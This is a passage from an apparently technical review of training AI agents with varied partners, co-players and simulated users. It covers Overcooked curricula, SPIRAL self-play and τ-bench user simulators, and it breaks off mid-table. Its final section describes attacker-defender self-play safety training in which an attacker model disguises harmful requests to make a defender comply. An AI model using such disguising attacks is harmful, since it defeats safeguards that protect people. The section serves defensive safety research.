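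Villin and colleagues tested their students with familiar partners and with partners from a population hidden during training, including some that adapted to the student. The tasks included a cooking game from Melting Pot, a collection of multi-agent tests. They report that their students were more robust than those trained with self-play, fictitious play or a uniform mixture of partners. The hidden partners were trained policies, so these results don't show how the students would cope with people.

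### Who counts as a good partner

All these methods require deciding which partners the student should be ready for. Wang and colleagues assume that partners in deployment will be competent and act in good faith. The designers choose the weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, which determine how much competence counts relative to regret.

This example illustrates how much this choice can matter, using invented returns and a simplified version of the objective, $CR + \lambda V(\text{best response})$, from the start of a game.

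| Partner | Best response's return | Student's return | Score at $\lambda = 0$ | Score at $\lambda = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice who makes many mistakes | 60 | 10 | 50 | 110 |
| Expert with an unfamiliar routine | 100 | 60 | 40 | 140 |

The novice ranks first if $\lambda$ is below 0.25, and the expert ranks first above that. The ranking changes with $\lambda$ even though the partners stay the same and neither is a saboteur. A designer who expects the student to work with beginners would want a lower $\lambda$ than one who expects it to work with trained staff.

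The best weights in the ROTATE experiments also depended on the task. In Counter Circuit, Asymmetric Advantages and Forced Coordination, students generalised best after training with intermediate weights. In the other three tasks, higher weights worked better. Students generally earned higher returns during training when their partners were more cooperative, so a high training return doesn't show that the designer has chosen the right partners.

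Good faith is harder to define than competence, because the same behaviour can have different causes. Wang and colleagues give the example of a robot cook in a narrow corridor that stops for the rest of the game if someone comes too close. A safety rule could produce this behaviour, but so could training to ruin games with strangers. Wang and colleagues therefore define sabotage by the partner's training objective rather than its behaviour.

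That distinction explains where the behaviour came from, but the score depends only on returns. Once the robot has stopped, nobody can deliver a dish, so $\lambda_1$ penalises it whatever its reason for stopping. A curriculum may then avoid a partner that could teach the student to keep its distance. If such robots are common in real kitchens, the designer should add them to the population instead of relying on the objective to generate them.

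In GOAT, which partners count as realistic depends largely on the recordings used to train the model. A model trained on agents that always finish the task has little basis for generating a person who gets distracted or refuses an unsafe request. Chaudhary and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs enough data for the model to learn more than a few examples.

Villin and colleagues give each training partner a different balance between its own reward and the group's, and a different aversion to losses. The partners then train separately in groups of different sizes, and each group develops its own habits. Some partners are somewhat selfish or cautious, but the designer decides when creating them how selfish or cautious they can be.

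Choosing test partners involves the same judgement. If a designer excludes beginners and robots with safety stops from both training and testing, the student can get an excellent score without being able to work with either. Reporting separate results for beginners, experts and robots with safety stops would reveal the gap, if each group's returns appear next to the best return possible with that group.

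## Choosing partners and environments together in cooperative games

ROTATE and GOAT prepare a student for unfamiliar partners in one kitchen at a time. A student that also has to cook in unfamiliar kitchens needs a curriculum that chooses both the partner and the kitchen. Most experiments with such curricula use the game Overcooked, in which two cooks earn 20 points for each soup they serve. They put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it on a plate and carry it to a serving hatch. A game usually lasts 400 steps.

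How much the partner matters depends on the layout. In Forced Coordination, a counter separates the cooks. One can reach the onions and plates and the other the pots and the hatch, so every soup takes four hand-overs. If the partner stands still, nobody can deliver anything, so the student's regret is zero and the pairing is worthless for training. In Asymmetric Advantages, each cook can work alone, so a student that waits for a motionless partner to help has high regret, which makes the same partner valuable for training.

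Good partners still help in Asymmetric Advantages, because each cook is close to some things and far from others. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) lists it among the layouts where a high score requires collaboration.

### A benchmark with new kitchens and new partners

*The Overcooked Generalisation Challenge* (Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues, 2024; published in Transactions on Machine Learning Research in 2025) tested whether existing curricula prepare a student for both kinds of novelty. During training, each curriculum generates kitchens with 1 to 15 walls and one or two of each object, such as pots and onion piles. The student never trains in the test kitchens, which are the five standard Overcooked layouts and 32 others, many of them rotated, mirrored or narrowed versions of simple layouts.

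Ruhdorfer and colleagues compared domain randomisation, PLR, ACCEL and a version of PAIRED that uses a population of learners. All four methods choose only the kitchen, not the partner, because the two cooks learn together. The researchers left out MAESTRO because they considered its way of choosing opponents hard to adapt to cooperation.

Each method had five training runs of about 400 million steps each. The table shows the average score per game in the five standard kitchens when the student cooks with a copy of itself. The second network adds a *mixture of experts*, which divides the processing among several smaller networks. For comparison, the last row shows students trained directly in the test kitchens.

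| Training | Standard network | Network with mixture of experts |
|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| PLR | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| ACCEL | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| PAIRED | 0.5 | 13.1 |
| In the test kitchens | 204.4 | 216.8 |

Students trained with the best curriculum delivered less than one soup per game, while students trained in the test kitchens delivered about eleven. PAIRED's lead also depended on the network, since it did worse than domain randomisation with the standard one.

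In the 32 altered kitchens, PAIRED's students averaged 19.9 points, compared with 13.1 for domain randomisation and less than 1 for PLR and ACCEL. But domain randomisation did better than PAIRED in the two groups of narrow kitchens, by 11.3 to 4.7 and 10.3 to 8.4. Rotating or mirroring a kitchen changes only the directions in the best strategy, yet the students' scores varied widely between such versions, so they had probably learned specific routes more than general principles.

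To test students with unfamiliar partners, Ruhdorfer and colleagues trained a population of 24 agents for each standard kitchen, including some that had stopped training early. PAIRED's students did better with these partners than a cook that stood still or acted at random did, but often only slightly better than the random cook. They also did badly with students from other PAIRED runs in the three kitchens that require close coordination. In the simpler kitchens, they sometimes scored higher with students from other runs than with copies of themselves.

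These partner tests can't show much about how well the students work with others. The students could barely cook in the same kitchens with copies of themselves, and a student that can't find a route to the pot will fail with any partner.

The main obstacle seems to have been the randomly generated kitchens. About a quarter were unsolvable, and many others required long, roundabout routes. PLR and ACCEL depend on random kitchens and on scores from the student's own games. If the student hardly ever delivers a soup, those scores probably contain little information about which kitchens to repeat. PAIRED's teacher can learn to put the objects in workable places, which may explain its advantage.

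Ruhdorfer and colleagues also found that the curricula tended towards simple, open kitchens. These make early success easier, but they also make it easiest for a cook to ignore its partner. A curriculum that scores only kitchens can therefore remove the need to cooperate without this showing in the training scores.

### Low return as a joint score

You, Ha and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, adapted MAESTRO to Overcooked so that the curriculum chooses kitchens and partners together. They kept MAESTRO's frozen partners and separate buffers, but each buffer now stores the kitchens with the lowest returns instead of the highest estimated regret, and the method favours the partner with the lowest return in its buffer:

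$$c^* \in \arg\min_{c}\ \min_{\theta \in \Lambda(c)} \text{Return}(\theta, c).$$

When it replays a kitchen from that partner's buffer, it again favours kitchens with low returns, while keeping the usual share for kitchens the student hasn't played recently.

You et al. argue that regret suits zero-sum games but conflicts with the goal of cooperation. This argument is weak because, when the reward is shared, reducing the student's regret makes the pair more successful, as in ROTATE.

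They generated 6,000 kitchens and used a path-finding program to check that the cooks could reach the equipment. After training, they tested the students in five unfamiliar kitchens with a *human proxy*, a program whose settings earlier work had fitted to human play. The return-based method scored higher than MAESTRO, PLR and domain randomisation in all five. Replacing regret with return also improved PLR in all five, so the benefit was not limited to one way of choosing partners.

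The paper reports these scores as bar charts, based on 100 games with students from three training runs. If two methods were equally good, a given method's three runs would all beat the other's three by luck one time in 20. The five kitchens aren't five independent tests, because the same students played in all of them.

Another problem is that the losing score, Positive Value Loss (PVL), only estimates regret. It averages good surprises, which tend to be larger where more points are available. In the invented example below, each game lasts one step, the student always predicts its average return, and it gets each of the two listed returns half the time.

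| Kitchen | Best response's average return | Student's returns | Student's average | Regret | PVL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped | 60 | 0 or 40 | 20 | 40 | 10 |
| Roomy | 200 | 140 or 220 | 180 | 20 | 20 |
| No route to the pot | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

PVL is highest in the roomy kitchen, even though true regret is highest in the cramped one. The kitchen with no route to the pot has the lowest return. If a solvability check removes that kitchen, the cramped one has the lowest return of those left, so choosing by lowest return gives the same result as choosing by true regret.

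The contents of the buffers fit this explanation. You et al. classified kitchens by how many points a trained student earned there with the human proxy. During training, the return-based buffers filled with very hard kitchens, while MAESTRO's filled with easy ones. In tests with other trained agents, PLR and MAESTRO did worse than domain randomisation, which uses no score. The experiment is therefore good evidence against PVL in Overcooked, but not against regret.

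Low return was a workable score here because the kitchens and partners were limited to kitchens that had passed a check and partners that were earlier students, rather than cooks designed to fail. *Unsupervised Partner Design Enables Robust Ad-hoc Teamwork* reports preliminary experiments without such limits, in which choosing the lowest returns led to nearly random partners and unsolvable kitchens, and learning stalled. You et al. acknowledge that their method can pick pairs that are too hard and suggest learnability as a possible replacement for low return.

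Twenty people from a local student community also played with the trained student agents. The return-based agent earned the most in four of the five kitchens. The exception was the hardest kitchen, where one might have expected a curriculum of difficult partner-environment pairs to help most. Participants preferred the return-based agent overall.

### Partners made from the student's own policy

Earlier versions of the student offer limited variety, and training a separate population takes a lot of compute. *Unsupervised Partner Design Enables Robust Ad-hoc Teamwork*, which appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, avoids both by making partners from the current student. Its method, UPD, mixes the student's policy with random behaviour:

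$$\pi_{\text{partner}} = \varepsilon\,\pi_{\text{random}} + (1-\varepsilon)\,\pi_{\text{student}}.$$

At $\varepsilon = 0$ the partner is a copy of the student, and at $\varepsilon = 1$ it acts entirely at random. An earlier method, E3T, uses the same mixture but requires the designer to set $\varepsilon$ for each kitchen. UPD finds useful values during training, in four steps:

1. It draws $\varepsilon$ uniformly between 0 and 1 for each candidate partner.
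2. It gives some candidates a lasting preference for certain actions. Overcooked has six actions (four moves, "interact" and "stay"), and UPD draws a random set of six probabilities for them. For the other candidates, the random part chooses all six actions equally often.
3. The student plays ten games with each candidate, and the variance of the returns becomes the candidate's score.
4. From 8,192 candidates, UPD keeps the 512 with the highest scores as training partners. It replaces them with a new selection after every fourth round of training.

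Suppose $\varepsilon = 0.4$ and the student, in its current position, would interact with probability 0.8 and move left with probability 0.05. If the random part interacts 6% of the time and moves left 70% of the time, the partner interacts with probability $0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.4 \times 0.06 \approx 0.50$ and moves left with probability 0.31. The partner cooks roughly as the student does but tends to drift left.

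Variance extends learnability to games without a clear success or failure. If a game earns either 0 or $R_{\max}$ and the student succeeds with probability $p$, the variance is

$$\text{Var}(R) = p(1-p)\,R_{\max}^2,$$

which is learnability multiplied by a constant.

In the Coordination Ring, Counter Circuit and Forced Coordination kitchens, where cooks have to coordinate, UPD favoured partners that behaved similarly to the student. It favoured more random partners in Cramped Room and Asymmetric Advantages, where there is more room for error. This supports the idea that a partner's training value depends on the layout. The selected partners also tended to prefer one direction at first, such as right, and the opposite direction later. This is probably because the student had become used to the first preference, so switching to the opposite one made its returns vary more.

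### UPD's results in single kitchens

The average scores below are from the 2025 preprint. For each kitchen, the researchers trained six students per method and tested them with four to nine unfamiliar partners. The partners included agents trained to have incompatible routines, planning programs, cooks that did only one task, and agents that stood still or acted at random. FCP and MEP train the student with a population of 48 ready-made partners.

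| Method | Cramped Room | Asymmetric Advantages | Coordination Ring | Counter Circuit | Forced Coordination | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 64.0 | 64.4 | 25.2 | 14.5 | 33.4 | 40.3 |
| FCP | 44.2 | 68.6 | 48.2 | 14.4 | **50.6** | 45.2 |
| MEP | 100.5 | 136.2 | 40.3 | 12.7 | 48.8 | 67.7 |
| E3T | 101.3 | 127.9 | 58.4 | 55.0 | 41.3 | 76.8 |
| UPD without selection | 106.9 | 164.0 | 68.9 | **64.5** | 45.7 | 90.0 |
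| UPD | **108.1** | **181.4** | **69.2** | **64.5** | 48.7 | 94.4 |

UPD had the highest average, but FCP and MEP were slightly ahead in Forced Coordination. UPD beat FCP by a wide margin in the other kitchens, even though the researchers trained the FCP and MEP students for up to twice as many steps.

Most of UPD's advantage comes from the variety of its partners rather than from selecting candidates by learnability. Training with random candidates from the same generator gave 90.0 points, and choosing the most learnable ones raised this to 94.4. About four fifths of that increase came from the Asymmetric Advantages layout. In Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, selection made almost no difference.

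Selection also requires many extra games. If each scoring game runs for 400 steps, one batch of 8,192 candidates takes about 33 million steps, while the student trains for only about 0.8 million between batches. The 50 million training steps the preprint lists for a whole run evidently don't include these games. Scoring games run in parallel and don't train the student, so each step takes less time than a training step, but a designer with limited compute might reasonably skip the scoring and keep the varied partners.

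The choice of test partners may favour UPD. UPD's generator produces the same random partner at $\varepsilon = 1$, and the partner that stands still is close to a random one with a strong preference for "stay". The incompatible agents and single-task cooks are a fairer test, since they follow routines that don't come from the generator. UPD did best with most types of partner, though MEP was slightly better with a cook that handled only onions.

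The ICML version of *Unsupervised Partner Design Enables Robust Ad-hoc Teamwork* adds tests in Level-Based Foraging and claims that UPD consistently achieves "strong performance", whereas the preprint claimed that UPD consistently outperformed the baselines. Some default settings in the code differed from the paper, and the researchers corrected them in October 2026. With the published students, the code gives 69.3 points in Coordination Ring, in line with the table.

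Twelve people also played a total of 144 games with students trained by UPD, E3T, MEP and self-play, in three kitchens each. They scored significantly higher with UPD's students than with any of the others, and found them more adaptive, more human-like and less frustrating. This is encouraging, but all the participants were between 26 and 34 years old, and the preprint's main text and appendix are inconsistent about one of the three kitchens. MEP and E3T also ranked in a different order with people than with the test programs, so the scores in the table may not reliably predict how well students cooperate with people.

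### Scoring partner and kitchen as a pair

UPD's joint version, JUPD, draws a random kitchen along with each candidate partner and scores the pair. The variance would give too much weight to productive kitchens, because doubling every return quadruples it. JUPD therefore divides the variance by the squared average return:

$$\text{score}(\theta, c) = \frac{\text{Var}(R)}{(\text{mean of } R)^2}.$$

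This solves the scale problem but also changes which difficulty scores highest. If a game can only succeed or fail, the new score equals $(1-p)/p$. The table applies both formulas to ten games, with a return of 1 for success.

| Successes in ten games | Variance | JUPD's score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Undefined (0/0) |
| 1 | 0.09 | 9 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 9 | 0.09 | 0.11 |

Variance is highest for the pair with which the student succeeds half the time, whereas JUPD's score is highest for the pair with which the student succeeds only once. In games of this kind, JUPD therefore favors the hardest pairs that the student has managed at least once, much as the return-based method does after checking for solvability.

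Ten games are a small sample for such a score. If the student succeeds with a pair only 2% of the time, it has an 18% chance of at least one success in ten games, and a single success gives the pair the highest possible score. Overcooked returns usually take more than two values, which makes the effect less extreme, but a kitchen where the student rarely delivers more than one soup is close to the two-value case.

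The preprint tested JUPD in a smaller version of the Overcooked Generalisation Challenge, with 5 × 5-cell kitchens and a billion training steps. The generator still produced some unsolvable kitchens. The table gives average scores with unfamiliar partners in three standard layouts that the students had not trained in. The last column is calculated from the other three.

| Training kitchens | Training partners | Cramped Room | Coordination Ring | Forced Coordination | Average |
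|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Copy of the student | 41.4 | 20.3 | 12.7 | 24.8 |
| Random | Random | 86.4 | 53.6 | 9.7 | 49.9 |
| Chosen by learnability | Student's policy, half random | 81.7 | 41.1 | 7.4 | 43.4 |
| Chosen with the partner (JUPD) | Chosen with the kitchen (JUPD) | **97.0** | **60.0** | **17.1** | **58.0** |

Choosing kitchens and partners jointly raised the average by 8 points compared with choosing both at random. Choosing kitchens by learnability while keeping the partners half random did worse than choosing both at random, so a good method for scoring kitchens didn't compensate for a fixed kind of partner. However, this comparison changes both the kitchen selection and the partners, so it can't show how useful the kitchen scores were by themselves.

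Generalising to new partners and new kitchens together remains hardest where the student depends most on its partner. In Forced Coordination, even JUPD's students delivered less than one soup per game. Students that UPD trained only in that kitchen earned a reward of 48.7, almost three times as much as JUPD's students. In Cramped Room, the gap between the two groups was only about 10%. These comparisons are rough because the two versions of the game give the student slightly different observations.

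### What a modified copy cannot do

UPD's partners can be clumsy, passive or biased towards certain actions, but any skill they have comes from the student. If the student always carries onions clockwise around the kitchen, UPD can't easily make a partner that is good at carrying them anticlockwise.

Suppose the anticlockwise route takes eight specific actions that the student would never choose. A random partner would produce this sequence about once in $6^8$ attempts, or 1 in 1.7 million. A lasting preference for some actions helps little if the route requires moves in all four directions. If the route uses each direction twice, a partner that chose only among those four moves, with equal probability, would still succeed only once in 65,536 attempts. A partner that got round the kitchen this way would also have no cooking skill, because at $\varepsilon = 1$ it keeps nothing of the student's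 policy.

The random part also picks a new action at every step without following a plan. A person who decides to handle only plates will ignore the onions for the whole game, whereas a UPD partner may avoid onions for a few steps and then pick one up. The preprint acknowledges that the generator mainly covers competence and simple action preferences, and suggests richer generators that could give partners different goals.

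An advantage of this limitation is that the generator has no incentive to sabotage the student, so UPD doesn't need ROTATE's safeguards. But the generator also can't produce a willing expert with an unfamiliar routine, and the student could learn a lot from such a partner.

*PopGen* (2026) indicates that variety matters in what partners do as well as in how well they do it. It trains a student with partners that behave in meaningfully different ways. In Overcooked, the student carried out all the cooking tasks, while students trained with self-play, FCP and MEP almost never put an onion in the pot. The self-play and FCP students earned no reward with their worst partners. The PopGen student's average advantage over CoMeDi, the strongest baseline, was less certain because the error bars overlapped.

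### Many kitchens with one partner

Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, vary the kitchen instead of the partner. Their method, CEC, trains a student by self-play across a very large number of generated kitchens. They report that the student then cooperates well with new partners, including people.

This could work because training across many kitchens teaches habits that are useful with any partner. In a single kitchen, two copies of the student can memorise a routine, such as always using the left-hand pot. No fixed routine works for long across thousands of kitchens, so the student has to pay attention to where the other cook is and what it is carrying.

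But two copies can also share a rule that works in every kitchen. Suppose both keep left whenever they meet in a corridor. They never collide, so they never learn what to do when a partner keeps right. Adding kitchens would expose the problem only if the rule failed in some of them, for example because a stove blocked the left side of the corridor. Varied kitchens can thus break habits tied to a particular place but leave more general conventions intact.

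Two tests by the group that developed UPD are less favourable to CEC than the original results. In the first, Ruhdorfer and colleagues retrained CEC's students and tested them in the 32 altered kitchens of their benchmark. The students averaged 0.46 points, compared with 19.9 for PAIRED's. In an analysis they describe as preliminary, the researchers explain that CEC had trained on variations of the standard test layouts, so its students had never needed to handle entirely new ones. The result mainly shows that the training kitchens weren't varied enough, which doesn't count against the idea that enough variety in kitchens could replace variety in partners.

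The second test is more relevant. The first row of the JUPD table is the preprint's version of CEC, which uses random kitchens and pairs the student with a copy of itself. The second row also uses random kitchens but varies the partner. The average rises from 24.8 to 49.9, a much larger gain than joint selection adds afterwards. In Forced Coordination, however, the CEC version scored slightly higher, at 12.7 points against 9.7. A random partner can block every soup there, so training with a competent copy may help more than training with varied partners.

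This comparison still has several weaknesses. The test population was adapted from the one for single kitchens, which included partners that act at random or stand still. UPD-style training prepares students for these partners. According to the preprint, CEC works well when the training kitchens resemble the test kitchens, but here they did not. CEC's training score also dropped towards the end of the run. Its developers might have obtained better results with their own generator and settings.

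For now, varied kitchens seem unlikely to fully replace varied partners, at least when some partners are incompetent. They may be a good substitute when partners are competent. Both possibilities are also open outside Overcooked. *Multi-Robot Open Adaptive Teaming Across Unseen Environments* (2026) reports that small drones and four-legged robots coordinated with unseen teammates in new surroundings, but this result doesn't show which kind of training variety they needed.

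A fairer experiment would fix the number of training games and the number of kitchen-partner pairs, and vary how those pairs are split between kitchens and partners. With 10,000 pairs, one student could train in 10,000 kitchens with a single kind of partner, another in 100 kitchens with 100 partners each, and a third in one kitchen with 10,000 partners. All the kitchens would have to be solvable and come from the same generator. The test would combine new kitchens with partners unlike those used in either training method, such as people and competent agents with unfamiliar routines.

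The experiment would also have to measure cooking skill separately from the ability to cooperate with new partners. Each student should play every test kitchen both with a copy of itself and with strangers. A student that earns 100 points with a copy and 60 with strangers can cook but loses 40% when the partner changes. One that earns 2 points with either loses nothing because it can't cook in the first place. If the student trained in 10,000 kitchens matched the one trained in 100 kitchens with 100 partners on both scores, varied kitchens would have replaced varied partners. If it did as well with a copy but worse with strangers, it would still need to train with different partners.

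## Language models as co-players in training environments

A language model that learns to negotiate, play cards or handle customer requests needs another participant to interact with, which in training is usually a second language model. In this setup, the environment is the written task with its tools and data, and the co-player is the second model, acting as opponent, customer or attacker.

Developers rarely compute regret for such tasks. *RISED* (2026), a paper on training one agent across many environments, notes that methods for selecting examples during training commonly use how much rewards vary or estimated difficulty. Both depend on how often the model succeeds, which depends on the co-player.

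### How the co-player affects the training signal

The co-player also affects how much the model learns from a task once training has selected it. Much of this training uses GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), in which the model attempts the same task several times and learns from the differences between attempts. If the attempts earn rewards $R_1, \ldots, R_n$ with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, attempt $i$ gets the *advantage*

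$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma + \eta},$$

where $\eta$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Training makes the choices in attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those in attempts with a negative advantage less likely. If all attempts succeed or all fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

In this invented example, an agent has to process a refund, and only the simulated customer changes. The last column gives the chance that a group of eight attempts contains at least one success and one failure.

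| Simulated customer | Success rate $p$ | Learnability $p(1-p)$ | Chance of a useful group |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the order number and the reason at once | 0.95 | 0.05 | 34% |
| Gives details only when asked | 0.50 | 0.25 | 99% |
| Keeps changing the request | 0.10 | 0.09 | 57% |

With the first customer, about two thirds of the groups are wasted, and a curriculum would drop the refund task as nearly solved. With the second customer, the same task is close to ideal for training.

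### Self-play and fixed opponents in SPIRAL

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained language models on three zero-sum games: noughts and crosses, a negotiation game and Kuhn poker, a very small form of poker. One model plays both sides. It writes out its reasoning before each move and receives 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw.

The two sides rarely have equal chances. In noughts and crosses, for example, moving first is an advantage. SPIRAL therefore keeps a running average of the return for each game and role, and trains on the difference between each return and that average. If first movers average 0.4 and second movers −0.4, a draw counts as −0.4 for the first mover and 0.4 for the second. Without this correction, the models stopped writing out their reasoning, and their accuracy on mathematics tests fell from 35% to 12%.

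The researchers compared self-play with training against three fixed opponents: a player that moves at random and two language models, Mistral-Small-3 and Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite. Training against the random player collapsed. Against the two language models, the trained model learned at first, but its progress then levelled off. The table gives the trained model's win rates during training against Gemini and, for self-play, against a copy of itself from 16 steps earlier.

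| Training step | Trained against Gemini: win rate | Self-play: win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.0% | 52.3% |
| 128 | 37.5% | 51.7% |
| 384 | 62.5% | 50.9% |

Liu, Yu and colleagues interpret the rise to 62.5% against Gemini as exploitation of a static opponent, and the steady 50–52% in self-play as a challenge that keeps up with the learner. The win rates alone don't establish either interpretation. Self-play normally produces a win rate near one half even without progress, and real progress would also raise the win rate against Gemini. Learnability against Gemini is 0.23 at both step 128 and step 384, so a curriculum that used it would still have rated Gemini as a good opponent at the end.

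The better evidence is that the models trained against Gemini gained less on reasoning tests. But they may also have gained less because they had little to learn from at first. At step 16 the student was winning no games against Gemini, while self-play offered an even match from the start. Training a new opponent against each finished model would help show which one had learned habits that only work against Gemini.

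Self-play improved results on eight tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge, none of which involve games. The table gives average scores before training, after imitating 25,000 games won by a larger model, and after self-play on all three games.

| Starting model | Before | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
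| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

The first three are base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions. They gained 8 to 10.5 points, while the other two gained 2 points or less. Much of the improvement may therefore come from learning to reason step by step, which the other two could already do. Training on Kuhn poker alone brought the smallest Qwen model to 43.4, so most of its gain didn't require a variety of games.

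SPIRAL also reports a case of co-player dependence. The researchers trained a specialist for each game and tested it against the other two specialists and against Gemini-2.0-Flash, a stronger model from the same family as the training opponent.

| Game | Specialist in | Win rate against other specialists | Win rate against Gemini-2.0-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noughts and crosses | Noughts and crosses | 57.5% | 56.6% |
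| Kuhn poker | Kuhn poker | 64.2% | 48.5% |
| Negotiation | Negotiation | 62.7% | 39.1% |
| Pig Dice (not used in training) | Negotiation | 1.1% | 98.6% |

In Pig Dice, where players decide when to stop rolling and keep their points, the negotiation specialist almost always beats Gemini but almost never beats the other specialists. An ordinary instruction-trained model also beat Gemini in 97.6% of games, so Gemini is probably bad at Pig Dice. A developer who tested the specialist only against Gemini would wrongly conclude that it had mastered the game.

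### When only the simulated user changes

In customer service and similar tasks, the co-player is a *user simulator*, a language model instructed to act as a person who wants something. It usually doesn't learn or receive a reward. It is closer to a partner than an opponent, because the agent succeeds by giving the user what the instructions specify.

Most of the evidence on simulators comes from testing finished agents rather than training them. Much of it uses τ-bench, which has 115 retail and 50 airline tasks. In each task, the agent talks to a simulated user, looks up records and changes bookings or orders within company rules. Success depends mainly on whether the database ends up in the correct state.

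*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent on the retail tasks and changed only the model that played the customer. *HAS-Bench* (2026) includes a similar check with GPT-4.1 as the agent on 60 of its own tasks. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.5 as the agent on τ-bench and also includes results with real people.

| Test | Agent | Lowest success rate with a simulator | Highest | Difference |
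|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seshadri and colleagues | GPT-4o | 67.0% (Sonnet 3.7) | 75.9% (Sonnet 4.5) | 8.9 points |
| *HAS-Bench* | GPT-4.1 | 26.7% | 40.0% | 13.3 points |
| Phan and colleagues | GPT-5.5 | 47.6% (Qwen3.5-4B) | 84.4% (a frontier model) | 36.8 points |

The first difference is the least certain, because each figure averages three runs with a standard deviation of more than 3 points. The last is far too large to be noise. With real people as users, the GPT-5.5 agent succeeded 63.6% of the time. The three frontier models therefore made the tasks too easy, raising the success rate by about 20 points, while the small Qwen model made them too hard, lowering it by 16. Simulators trained to act as users came within 10.3 points of the human result.

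*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) investigated why simulated users make tasks easier. It compared 451 people working through the τ-bench tasks with 31 simulators. The simulators were more cooperative and more alike than the people. They tended to give all the relevant information at the start, and when the agent made a mistake, they changed course instead of objecting. More capable models weren't reliably more realistic.

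The error can also go the other way, with a simulated user understating how well an agent does with people. In *UserRL*, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025) built eight conversational environments, trained agents in five of them, and tested the agents with people as well as with GPT-4o in two of the eight. One of these two was a guessing game, not used in training, in which the agent has to work out what the user is thinking of. The smaller agent solved 61% of its tasks with GPT-4o and 78% with people. GPT-4o mostly answered "yes", "no" or "maybe", while people treated the task as a shared game and added hints.

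These results are consistent if success depends on how much information the user volunteers. Simulated customers volunteer more than real ones, but GPT-4o volunteered less than people did in the guessing game. Lowering every score obtained with a simulator would therefore make some scores less accurate.

Such errors can cancel out in an average. Seshadri and colleagues also had people try 18 retail tasks with the agent, chosen so that its success rates with a simulated user were evenly spread from 0% to 100%. The agent's average success rate with participants in the United States was 45.2%, close to its 50% with the simulated user. But on the tasks where it had always failed with the simulated user, it succeeded with 30.8% of these participants, and on those where it had succeeded 60% of the time, it succeeded with only 39.0%.

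Part of the first gap is probably a selection effect. The researchers classified each task by five simulated runs, and a task with a true success rate of 20% has a 33% chance of failing all five. More runs with the same simulator would probably have raised the 0%.

The agent also succeeded more often with speakers of Standard American English (50.6%) than with speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.4%), and the gap was widest among people aged 55 and over. A single simulator gives each task one difficulty, even though a task's difficulty for the agent depends on the user.

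### Training with different simulated users

Fewer studies vary the simulator during training. Qian and colleagues trained agents with either GPT-4o or the cheaper Qwen3-32B as the simulated user, then tested both groups with GPT-4o. Training with GPT-4o generally gave better results, which the researchers suggest could be because those agents were tested with the same simulator they had trained with. Agents trained with Qwen3-32B still did well with GPT-4o, so what they learned wasn't limited to one simulator.

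Phan and colleagues avoided this problem by testing agents only with simulators they hadn't trained with. They built their own simulator, also called MIMESIS, from human conversations and trained it to reproduce 13 awkward habits of real users, such as withholding a requirement, gradually changing the goal or not answering a clarifying question. They then trained one agent with MIMESIS and another with GPT-5.5, and tested both with nine other simulators across eight environments.

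| User in the test | Agent trained with GPT-5.5 | Agent trained with MIMESIS | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 26.9 | 31.1 | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 25.8 | 27.2 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 26.3 | 30.9 | 4.6 |
| Average of all nine | 26.1 | 29.5 | 3.4 |

The agent trained with MIMESIS did better with all nine co-players, even GPT-5.6, with which an agent that had practised with GPT-5.5 might be expected to have an advantage. The nine comparisons aren't independent, though, because they involve the same trained agents, and the averages were published without margins of error.

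The experiment also doesn't explain why MIMESIS is the better training partner. Its users may be more realistic, more varied or just harder. If GPT-5.5 makes many tasks so easy that all attempts succeed, the agent learns little from them under GRPO, and any user that made the tasks harder might have helped. Training a third agent with GPT-5.5 instructed to be terse and evasive would help separate these explanations.

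None of the nine test users was a person. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) partly fills this gap by having people compare assistants trained with different simulators. Tests with simulators that an assistant hadn't trained with reproduced the differences found in the human study. Such tests may therefore be a useful substitute when a study with people is too expensive, and they are more informative than further tests with the training simulator.

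### Training an attacker and a defender together

Safety training has the same choice between fixed and changing opponents. Developers usually collect requests that get a model to produce harmful answers, then train the model to refuse them. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) instead trained the attacker and defender together, using one model for both roles.

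The attacker receives a harmful or harmless request and rewrites it. It tries to make the defender comply with harmful requests and refuse harmless ones by making them look suspicious. The defender answers, and a separate model judges whether the request and the answer were harmful and whether the defender refused. Without the harmless requests, the defender could win every game by refusing everything.

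The researchers compared this method with training the defender on a fixed set of attacks. They also tried adding ordinary conversations to both kinds of training to preserve general ability. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The first two results columns show the rate of harmful answers on two sets of disguised harmful requests.

| Training | Harmful answers, WildGuardTest | Harmful answers, WildJailbreak | Complies with harmless requests that look harmful | Win rate for general answers |
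|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.9% | 74.2% | 99.2% | 36.9% |
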